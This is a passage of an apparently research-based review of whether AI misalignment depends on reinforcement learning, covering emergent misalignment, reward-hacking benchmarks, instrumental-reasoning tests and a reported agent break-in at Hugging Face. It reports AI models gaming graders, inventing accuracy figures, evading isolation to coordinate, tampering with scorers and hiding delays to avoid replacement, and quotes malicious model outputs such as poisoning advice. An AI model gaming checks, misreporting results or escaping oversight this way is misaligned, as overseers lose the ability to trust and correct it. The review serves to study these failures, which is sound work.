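Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and an assistant replies with code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the examples labelled the code as insecure. The models included GPT-4o, which ran most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

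GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for its wish, it answered that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to a selected set of questions and 5.9% of answers to a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was affected less, and GPT-4o mini was affected only when the question asked for code.

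The malicious answers do not seem to come from the model losing its habit of refusing harmful requests. The researchers compared the model trained on insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with such requests, which gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often. The model trained on insecure code also still refused to provide a recipe for napalm.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. Betley and colleagues produced it by training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and the models gave malicious answers 40% of the time.

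The effect may be less general than these results suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently across repeated runs. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, when the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often prevented it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes.

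The fine-tuning in these experiments was purely supervised, but GPT-4o's earlier training had included RL, so we cannot tell from GPT-4o whether the effect depends on earlier RL. The four small models that Tice and colleagues trained without RL are better evidence. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, even the model trained on extra stories about well-behaved AIs. So emergent misalignment does not require RL. However, these models had already learned to act as assistants, so the experiments did not test a raw base model.

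Some evidence suggests that pretraining contributes to the misalignment that appears after narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations while it read a test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted how misaligned the model's answer to that question would be after the fine-tuning, whether they came from the pretrained model or the finished assistant.

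Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona learned in pretraining, the model infers a bad intention from the data, or something about the training process itself is responsible. To illustrate the second, suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant in the text is malicious, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to hand over unsafe code without a warning. Three such examples would raise the probability of malice from 1% to about 91%. Gradient descent does not calculate this explicitly, but it may have a similar effect.

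Emergent misalignment shows that supervised training can produce behaviour that was not in its examples. It is much weaker evidence of goal pursuit, because most of the answers were opinions and advice rather than actions, and the models had no score to over-optimise. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told Quanta Magazine that the models were "not coherent", since the same model sometimes gave a nice answer and sometimes a malicious one.

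Another 2025 experiment, *School of Reward Hacks* by Taylor and colleagues, is closer to over-optimisation. It used supervised fine-tuning to train models on many harmless examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score works. According to Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the models went on to cheat in new settings, and some also showed unrelated harmful behaviour. Supervised training can therefore teach a general habit of gaming scores, at least if the examples demonstrate it.

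### A wrong rule from ten examples

An older experiment shows a model following the wrong goal without RL or harmful examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten worked examples, without changing its weights. In each example, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6. The computer asks for the value of *j*, then of *o*, and then gives the answer.

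Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknown variables well. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering, despite instructions to provide the value once it knew all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as computing the expression with as few questions as possible, and the goal Gopher followed as asking at least one question first; all ten examples fit both goals.

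They define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that fits an unintended goal in a model capable of the intended task, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. Ngo and colleagues, whose definition of a goal requires internal representation, would probably want more evidence, because Gopher may simply have continued a pattern in which the computer's first reply is always a question. The example does show that the ambiguity found in Langosco's key-collecting agent can also arise from a prompt, although here it led only to a pointless question.

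### Comparing finished models

Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that gave them more opportunity to cheat than insecure code or arithmetic does, such as searching a large log file or training a small prediction program. Each model worked as an agent with a command line. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its work and noticed that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file along with invented accuracy figures.

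The most useful comparison is between two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek applied RL directly to that base to make R1-Zero, while Thaman describes V3's further training as "SFT-focused". The table shows both alongside three other models. Success means the final answer passed a hidden check. The hard tasks took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

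| Model | Success | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Each model had roughly 275 scored steps and task chains, so R1-Zero's cheating rate on the standard tasks implies about 38 cases, and V3's implies one or two. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and greater ability doesn't seem to explain it, since the two models succeeded about equally often. Thaman also found that at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models that relied more on RL for reasoning cheated more.

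But the comparison does not isolate RL. The label "SFT-focused" does not rule out RL in V3's training. R1-Zero also lacked the supervised stage in which a model learns how a helpful assistant behaves, so its cheating could come from that omission as well as from RL. Claude Opus 4.5 had RL too and never cheated on the standard tasks. Thaman calls the comparison observational, and none of the 13 models was a base model.

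Cheating became much more common when a chain of tasks reached five steps, the first point at which the agent could no longer check its own work. Making the test environment more secure cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without significantly lowering the success rate. Where the models showed their reasoning, 72% of the cheating runs included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient. These justifications suggest a habit of doing whatever passes the check more than they suggest malice.

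Thaman also mentions a 2025 study by Palisade Research, in which reasoning models including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 gamed a chess task. This is evidence from another setting, but such a study can't identify RL as the cause, because finished reasoning models differ from older chatbots in many other ways.

### Following one model through its training

Testing the same model before and after RL removes many of these differences. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) does this with programming tasks and a grader that the model could exploit. The model never cheated before RL, but afterwards it cheated in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the cheating, but it also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy.

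*Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned three models on filtered synthetic data, then trained them with RL in an environment where they could cheat. It measured cheating on a separate programming test. One model's cheating rate rose from 4% at the start to 41% after RL, and another's rose from 3% to 38%. The paper reports that cheating increased after both supervised fine-tuning and RL, except that the third model's rate was still only 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after RL. Supervised training therefore accounted for some of the cheating in some models, but RL had the clearer effect.

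One of the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) explains that earlier RL can strengthen or hide the cheating that a new experiment is meant to produce. The researchers therefore chose two small models from late 2024, before RL on automatically checked answers became a standard part of training. Those models may still have had some training on human preferences.

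It is less clear whether learning to cheat makes a model dangerous in other ways. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models with different kinds of character training that were deliberately rewarded for cheating during RL. Afterwards, they took harmful actions slightly more often when acting as agents, but extreme misalignment stayed close to zero. In a 2025 study of Anthropic's own training environments, summarised by Thaman, a model that learned to cheat did go on to deceive and sabotage in some tests. Whether cheating leads to other harmful behaviour seems to depend on the model and its other training.

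Cheating is also different from seeking instrumental goals such as avoiding shutdown. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue such goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to test OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with seven billion weights. The model's developers had released copies from many points in its training, so the researchers could give the same 76 tasks to 16 versions.

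The tasks are written scenarios. In one, the model manages a project that is delayed when a team member falls ill, and it has to report to a boss who may replace it. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained instrumental reasoning, such as hiding the delay to avoid being replaced.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% |
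| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in RL and then fell below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also ended lower, at 22.4% after RL compared with 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The first increase came before RL began, during training on fixed pairs of answers. That increase could be due to chance, since 18 tasks changed in one direction and 8 in the other.

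Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. This fits the other results, in which RL increased cheating when it earned reward but did not increase unrewarded instrumental reasoning.

The evidence for the decline has several weaknesses. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have ended before any plan appeared. Some prompts come close to requesting the behaviour they test for, such as one that asks for steps humans might not notice. The earliest version tested had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the study provides no rate for the base model.

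### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. During the test, some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited staff from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other but found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

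In each task in the test, an agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and return a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

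The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flag without exploiting anything. But some had read a description of the test online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to fool this check, such as tampering with the scorer or the records of their own actions. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI attributes the attack more to attempts to find solutions online.

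OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check. Most of the agents already had a flag that would have passed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This fits over-optimisation of a score. The score was a proxy for whether a model could exploit a flaw, which the test was meant to measure. Submitting a reconstructed flag would have satisfied the proxy without achieving the purpose, much like deleting the hospital's waiting list. The agents went further and damaged something that the test's designers cared about much more than the result. OpenAI also reports that some agents turned to riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning. The agents sought passwords and access to other computers because these might help later, so these were instrumental goals in a real system.

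However, the agents did not behave like one machine with one fixed goal. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected things that might be useful to the group. METR found that some risked their own scores by running experiments to provide information for others. Agents also adopted goals from each other's messages and interfered with each other's work. A group of networks that each pursued only its own score would not obviously behave like this, although sharing information could have helped many of them to pass.

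RL probably contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during an RL run that helped to produce the model mainly responsible, and that training then reinforced the cheating. The company says this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. Turner's account of reward would predict this effect. But OpenAI did not run the same test with an equally capable model that had no RL. METR's investigators also had only six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

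### A different failure for each loss

In 2026, an AI safety researcher proposed that each method of training a language model leads to its own kind of misalignment. On this view, increasing a method's share of the training produces more of that kind of misalignment.

| What training rewards | Expected failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Sydney, Bing's 2023 chatbot |
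| Human approval | Flattery | A version of GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Meeting the letter of the task by any means | The Hugging Face incident |
| Approval from another model | Tricking the judge when the task is hard | Agents that pass off poor work as good |

The proposal fits much of the evidence. Emergent misalignment produces the kind of malice that people write about, and the July agents were preoccupied with an automatic scorer. Under the proposal, one model could also fail in several ways, depending on the kind of test it seems to be taking.

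Microsoft's chatbot Sydney picked fights with users and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. The proposal claims that Sydney was trained without RL, which would make it an especially useful case, but outsiders cannot easily check this, so it is weak evidence about models without RL. A reader of the proposal also pointed out that other chatbots of the time had learned from human text and behaved much less strangely. Imitation may therefore explain why Sydney's faults were human ones, but not why it had so many.

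At first sight, the OLMo results also fit the proposal poorly, because a long period of RL with automatic checks reduced instrumental reasoning. A defender of the proposal could reply that the ruthless behaviour would not appear in written scenarios about bosses and conferences, because these don't look like tests with an automatic check.

The proposal includes the concession that if a model trained on automatic checks has become a ruthless optimiser, supervised fine-tuning on its outputs can produce another. The second model is trained with the ordinary imitation loss but fails in the way expected from RL. The results of Taylor and colleagues point the same way, since their models learned to game scores from examples alone. Predicting how a model will fail therefore requires knowing where its training data came from, as well as its loss function.

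### What the comparisons mix together

Mixing supervised training and RL seriously complicates comparisons between "supervised" and "RL" models. A supervised model may cheat because it was distilled from an RL-trained model that does, which would make RL look less important than it is. Developers can also hide the effect of supervised training by using RL to remove bad habits that came from the data.

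Removing visible cheating from the data may not solve this. The survey *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that one language model can pass traits to another through hidden signals in its outputs. It also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which training on documents about reward hacking led a model to hack rewards. Recent web text contains many such documents, as well as text from RL-trained models, so even a new base model is not completely free of RL's influence.

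Models with more RL are also usually more capable, and a more capable agent finds more ways to cheat. A weaker model might look for ways to cheat just as often but find none. This is less of a concern for V3 and R1-Zero, which had similar success rates, but the success rate on a set of tasks may miss differences in the ability to find loopholes.

Developers also give RL-trained agents longer tasks. A model with a 1% chance of cheating at every step will cheat in about 10% of 10-step tasks and about 63% of 100-step tasks. Comparing rates per task would therefore make a model given the longer tasks look about six times as dishonest as an equally cheating-prone model given the shorter ones. Hägele and colleagues found that longer tasks also make models' errors less consistent, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure reflects a goal at all.

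The agents in the July incident were highly capable, had been trained with RL for months, used enormous amounts of reasoning, faced impossible tasks and could talk to each other. Changing any one of these conditions might have prevented the attack.

### The experiment that is missing

A controlled experiment would start with one base model, pretrained on text containing no output from other language models. Researchers would make several copies and train each one differently, using the same tasks and the same grader. The grader would need a flaw that let an agent pass without doing what the task was meant to achieve.

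| Version | Further training | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | Solutions written by people | Whether ordinary imitation leads to cheating |
| Random attempts | The model's own attempts, chosen at random | Whether more training on its own text is enough |
| Filtered successes | Its own attempts that passed the grader, with new ones each round | Whether selection by outcome is enough with a supervised loss |
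| RL | RL with the same grader | Whether an RL algorithm adds anything |
| Distilled | The RL version's outputs, without any visible cheating | Whether the tendency passes through supervised data |

The researchers would then compare the versions at points where they solved the same number of tasks honestly, with the same tools, task lengths and limits on reasoning. They would also include the base model without further training, which the studies of cheating and instrumental goals usually leave out. Repeating each kind of training several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

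If training on filtered successes led to as much cheating as RL, selection by outcome would be the likely cause, and avoiding RL algorithms would offer little protection. If the RL version cheated much more than the filtered one at the same level of honest success, the case for treating RL as a special danger would be stronger. If the copy trained only on human solutions also exploited the flaw, the problem would come from imitation or pretraining.

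Cheating alone would not show that a model had a lasting goal. To test for one, researchers would need to change the grader after training, or tell the model truthfully that nobody would score its work. A model that had only learned a shortcut would probably keep using it even when it no longer worked. A model that pursued a high score should change its method for the new grader, or stop cheating when there was no score. Researchers could also give the model a way to protect its score by preventing people from interrupting it.

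The researchers would need to test each version on about 1,140 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between cheating rates of 2% and 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. Thaman's tests cost between $5 and $50 per run, so testing the five trained versions would cost between about $30,000 and $285,000, not including training.

Academic groups could do this with small open models, but these may not be capable enough to find the loopholes that matter. To study the largest models, researchers would need help from the companies that own them. METR has called for something similar after serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to work out how the motives behind an incident arose.

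## Which further capabilities would be required

The robot that floods its workplace needs far more capabilities than a model that ruins a program by editing the tests for its own code. The robot has to know what taps and water do, keep working for hours, and get past anyone who tries to switch it off. Supervised training alone has already given networks some of these capabilities, but researchers disagree about whether it could produce others.

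### Knowledge of the world and of its own situation

Broad knowledge makes over-optimisation worse because it lets a search find more plans. A model that has read about hospitals, databases and auditors could think of deleting a hospital's waiting list, and of ways to hide the deletion. Supervised training supplies such knowledge, since GPT-3 answered most trivia questions correctly after learning only to predict text.

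Ngo, Chan and Mindermann use the term "situational awareness" for a model's ability to work out which parts of its general knowledge are relevant to the context it is running in, and to use them when choosing what to do. A model can have learned many facts without having this further ability. For example, a model may have learned that AI companies test their models before release. A situationally aware model can also recognise that the message it is reading is probably part of such a test. It could then behave well in tests and pursue a proxy only where nobody checks, so good test results would be less reassuring. Deceptive alignment also requires situational awareness.

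In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues tested one ingredient of situational awareness using only supervised fine-tuning. They trained base models, including GPT-3, on documents that described invented chatbots, such as one that answers in German, but contained no example conversations. When a prompt named one of these chatbots, the models sometimes behaved as the documents described. This worked only if the documents restated each description in many ways, and it worked better in larger models. In *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024), Laine and colleagues gave 16 models a large set of questions about themselves and their circumstances. All of the models, including the base models, did better than chance, and chat models did better than the base models they came from. So prediction training supplies some situational awareness and later training adds to it, although later training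 usually mixes supervised learning with RL.

Pretraining text may also affect whether a model's goals extend to other copies of itself. People write about "Claude" as if it were one thing, although many copies run at once. So if RL later makes a model seek reward, it might care about the reward of every copy, including future ones. Some researchers think it is more likely to care only about its current task, because helping other copies can reduce its own reward during training. There is little evidence either way so far.

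### Steady pursuit over long tasks

Many harmful plans need a long series of steps, and a model that loses track halfway cannot complete them. METR measures how well models handle long tasks by timing skilled people on a range of tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as the current tasks can measure.

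A model needs to be very reliable to reach such a horizon. Suppose it has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. A model with a horizon of 3.5 minutes then has an 18% chance of failure per minute, and one with a horizon of 16 hours has a chance of about 0.07%. Only the second model has a realistic chance of completing a plan that takes a full working day.

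These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from RL. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview, developers also changed the models' size, pretraining data and tools. Even GPT-4 had some RL on human preferences. The models on METR's chart that had no RL are the oldest, such as GPT-2, which had a horizon of a few seconds but was also tiny by current standards. To isolate RL's share, METR would have to test a current model before and after RL, with the same tools. Even then, a base model might fail just because it continues the instructions instead of following them.

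A long horizon also does not mean that a model will persist in a goal nobody gave it. METR's tasks come with instructions, and a model that can work on an assignment for 16 hours may have no tendency to carry on afterwards. The best evidence about supervised training is that the small transformers imitated an optimiser's steps less reliably over long runs, but this does not show how long a large model could imitate them reliably.

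### Tools and memory

Tools let a model act, and their results give it something to optimise against. Schick and colleagues showed in *Toolformer* (2023) that a model can learn to use tools without an RL algorithm. They had GPT-J, a model trained only on prediction, insert requests to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. A program ran each request and kept it only if the result made the following words sufficiently easier to predict. For example, in the text "27 out of 60 pupils passed, or 45%", a request to divide 27 by 60, placed just before "45%", makes that figure easier to predict, so the program keeps it. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful requests included.

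This training selected requests that improved the model's predictions of fixed text, so it did not teach the model to use a search engine to change the world. A developer can add that aim after training by giving the model a goal and access to an email account.

With memory, a goal given in one prompt can persist, because a program can save the model's notes, including a sales target, and put them into the next prompt. Networks trained only on prediction can also use such notes to get better at a task. Supervised training has therefore supplied the skills needed to use tools and memory, and connecting the model to them takes only ordinary programming.

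### What RL adds to a base model

If RL only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, a base model has most of the ability to over-optimise, and other methods could bring it out. But if RL creates new abilities, a model trained without it might never become capable enough to be dangerous.

Researchers often study this question by measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. It solves about 1% of the problems with one attempt at each, and about 92% with 256 attempts. Suppose RL turns it into a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, so that it scores 50% with any number of attempts. RL has made the model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve.

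*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds. A correct answer could be a lucky guess, so the researchers also read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In one set of maths problems, the base model had solved 25 very hard questions, 24 of them by sound reasoning at least once.

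Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made models use good reasoning more often but did not add new kinds of reasoning. In their comparison, supervised distillation from a stronger model did let models solve new problems. However, the stronger model in such cases has often been trained with RL itself.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to draw out a base model's reasoning without further training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling picks the first opening 40% of the time, while power sampling picks it 84% of the time, because 0.4<sup>4</sup> is much larger than three times 0.2<sup>4</sup>. Sharpening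 only the choice of opening would instead favour the second, which is more likely overall.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this distribution. It repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics.

| Method | Maths problems solved | Programming problems solved |
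|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling, which favours likely tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Low-temperature sampling accounts for much of the improvement. Power sampling also generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a version that runs up to 12.6 times faster and is about as accurate. Both versions make a base model more capable by favouring outputs to which it already assigns high probability. Neither uses a reward or checks answers, so the improvement involves no selection by outcome.

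In an October 2026 reply, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that power sampling does not work on harder problems. They tested a base model with four billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. RL raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling brought no consistent gain. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

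Even making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait", a word the RL model often uses before checking its work, at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. The model seems to have learned from RL to make a few decisions well at the right moments. With 256 attempts, the base and RL models each solved about 61% of the problems, and the combination solved 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not show that RL created reasoning the base model could never produce.

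RL may add more when a model has to act in several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and asked it questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the second search depends on the result of the first. They trained one version by imitation of worked examples and another by RL, using the same 200 problems. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test questions, the original model solved 77, the imitation-trained version 73 and the RL-trained version 81.

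Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that RL gives agents new capabilities, but the RL version solved only five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original solved. That difference could easily be chance. The original model would also have a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it solves 1% of the time, so some of the five may not reflect a new capability. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because the RL version solved nine questions that the imitating version missed, while the reverse happened only once. Imitation had also made the model's searches much less varied. However, the study did not include a version trained on its own successful attempts, so the advantage could come from selecting attempts by outcome rather than from RL itself.

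There are also theoretical arguments on both sides. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that under standard RL, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because no attempt earns a reward. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can still build new reasoning by making the model better at the simpler parts of a problem. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 80%, it succeeds about a third of the time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides may be right at different stages, with RL first narrowing the range of what a model does and then widening it if training continues for long enough.

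In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to estimate how much of a language model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from RL. In an example whose numbers he admits are partly made up, pretraining raises the probability that a model writes a difficult proof from 10<sup>−50</sup> to 0.1%. RL on preferences then raises it to 1%, and RL on automatically checked answers to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 bits and RL about 8. Byrnes concludes that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, but adds that this may change if developers use much more RL.

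Counting bits understates how useful the last few bits can be. If a task needs three such proofs in a row, a model that succeeds at each 1% of the time completes the task once in a million attempts, while one that succeeds 30% of the time does so about once in 37. RL could therefore turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one even if it only adds reliability. Most of these experiments also used small models and far less RL than frontier developers use, so they may underestimate what RL now adds.

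### Learning beyond human data

Over-optimisation becomes harder to prevent when a system can find plans that no person has thought of. Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that imitation gives a system little ability to find such plans. An AI that invents new sciences or runs innovative companies for years must have some way of finding actions that work, since random actions would not. He believes only two ways succeed in practice. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

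He argues that imitators are not ruthless by default, since most of the people they imitate are not, whereas consequentialist systems are, because search turns a mild objective into an extreme one. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Superintelligence would have to go far beyond human data, so he expects it to be ruthless by default, whether it comes from a modified language model or an entirely different kind of AI.

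Byrnes supports the claim about imitation by imagining millions of language models sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years. Humans invented science and industry without training data from an outside source, but Byrnes thinks that current language models could not do the same. They handle a large, unfamiliar body of knowledge badly when it exists only in their prompt, so they would have to keep updating their weights. They would then need a way to choose which new ideas to train on. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so the process would need an objective to correct them. As the new training data grew, that objective would matter more and the original human text less. If every century added as much data as the models began with, human text would be only a tenth of the total after nine centuries.

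Some readers of the essay objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent things, since people do. A model's inability to invent would then mean that it imitates poorly, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics but cannot imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to apply it to a subject nobody has invented yet. Another reader suggested that developers could keep training a model's character while it learns, and that the model could check new ideas against its existing values. Byrnes doubts that this would keep working if the learning continued without limit.

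Another possible answer is that the objective need not be dangerous. The models could keep an idea if it correctly predicts experimental results, an accuracy test much like the loss in supervised learning. That would correct false beliefs without rewarding anyone for gaining power. But somebody would still have to decide which experiments to run and what to build with the results, based on what those choices are expected to achieve.

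In chess, supervised networks have outplayed the people they learned from. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves in games between weak players, rated no higher than 1000. When it always chose its most likely moves, it played at a rating of about 1500. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A network that copies these frequencies plays as badly as the players do, but one that always picks the most common move always finds the best one. This works because the players make different mistakes. In the same study, a network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the data.

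In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues replaced human moves as training data with evaluations from Stockfish, a chess program stronger than human players. Stockfish evaluated the possible moves in positions from ten million games, and a transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict these evaluations. The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, with no search while playing. It was better than nearly all humans but weaker than Stockfish.

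These results refute the simple claim that supervised training cannot exceed human performance, but they are less of a problem for Byrnes's argument. Averaging out mistakes cannot find a move that none of the players would consider, and Stockfish had already done the searching for the second network. There is usually no comparable program to supply the right answers in a science nobody has developed. The network that learned to find a key from random play also did better than its data, but only because a reward showed which random attempts had worked.

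### Obstacles in new science

Byrnes argues from how a system acquires its abilities, whereas Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, start from what a system would have to do. They consider tasks on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can list the steps to a cure in advance, so people have to specify such a task by its outcome. The work also runs into many different unforeseen obstacles, such as a missing skill, a faulty instrument or an unreliable supplier.

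A system cannot memorise a response to every obstacle of this kind, so it has to work out new strategies as it goes. The only thing the successful strategies have in common is that they lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen conclude that any system able to do such work will behave roughly like a consequentialist. They define a purely consequentialist goal by the condition

$$\mathrm{MI}(a;\, g \mid s) \leq \varepsilon$$

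Here *a* stands for the system's early actions, *s* for the later state of the world, and *g* for whether it achieved the goal. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and *ε* is a small number. If the goal is to have a cake on the table at five o'clock, the condition holds, because once you know the cake is there, it doesn't matter whether somebody baked it or bought it. The condition fails if the goal is to follow a certain recipe, because the cake on the table doesn't show whether the recipe was followed.

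They accept that constraints, such as a rule against lying, can limit how a system pursues its goal. But they expect simple constraints to fail under a strong search, because a system that follows such a rule can still mislead people with technically true statements. They also argue that the system would have to direct its own learning, since new science needs facts and methods that did not exist when its training ended. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent new methods of calculation.

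This argument does not rely on RL, so it also applies to a supervised system capable of the same work. If Barnett and Gillen are right, avoiding RL would make such a system safe only by making it unable to do the work. But the argument covers only systems that do nearly all of a large project themselves. A model that suggests experiments to human scientists can be useful without handling every obstacle, because the scientists keep working on the ones it can't handle.

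According to another 2026 proposal, RL would turn a language model into a dangerous consequentialist if it made up a large share of training and its tasks were long and required general problem-solving. Task length matters because money and influence are of little use to a model rewarded after a minute but might be very useful to one rewarded after a year. Varied tasks make the model more likely to carry the habit of choosing actions by their results into new situations. On this view, pretraining gives developers some leeway, because it shapes the model before RL does and acting like a decent person rarely makes a model worse at mathematics.

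A small open model showed less instrumental reasoning after a long period of RL on mathematics and code. This fits the three conditions, since such problems are short, but nobody has tested the conditions separately. The same reasoning should apply to repeated supervised training on successful attempts, if the attempts last a year and cover every kind of work.

### Whether developers would stop short

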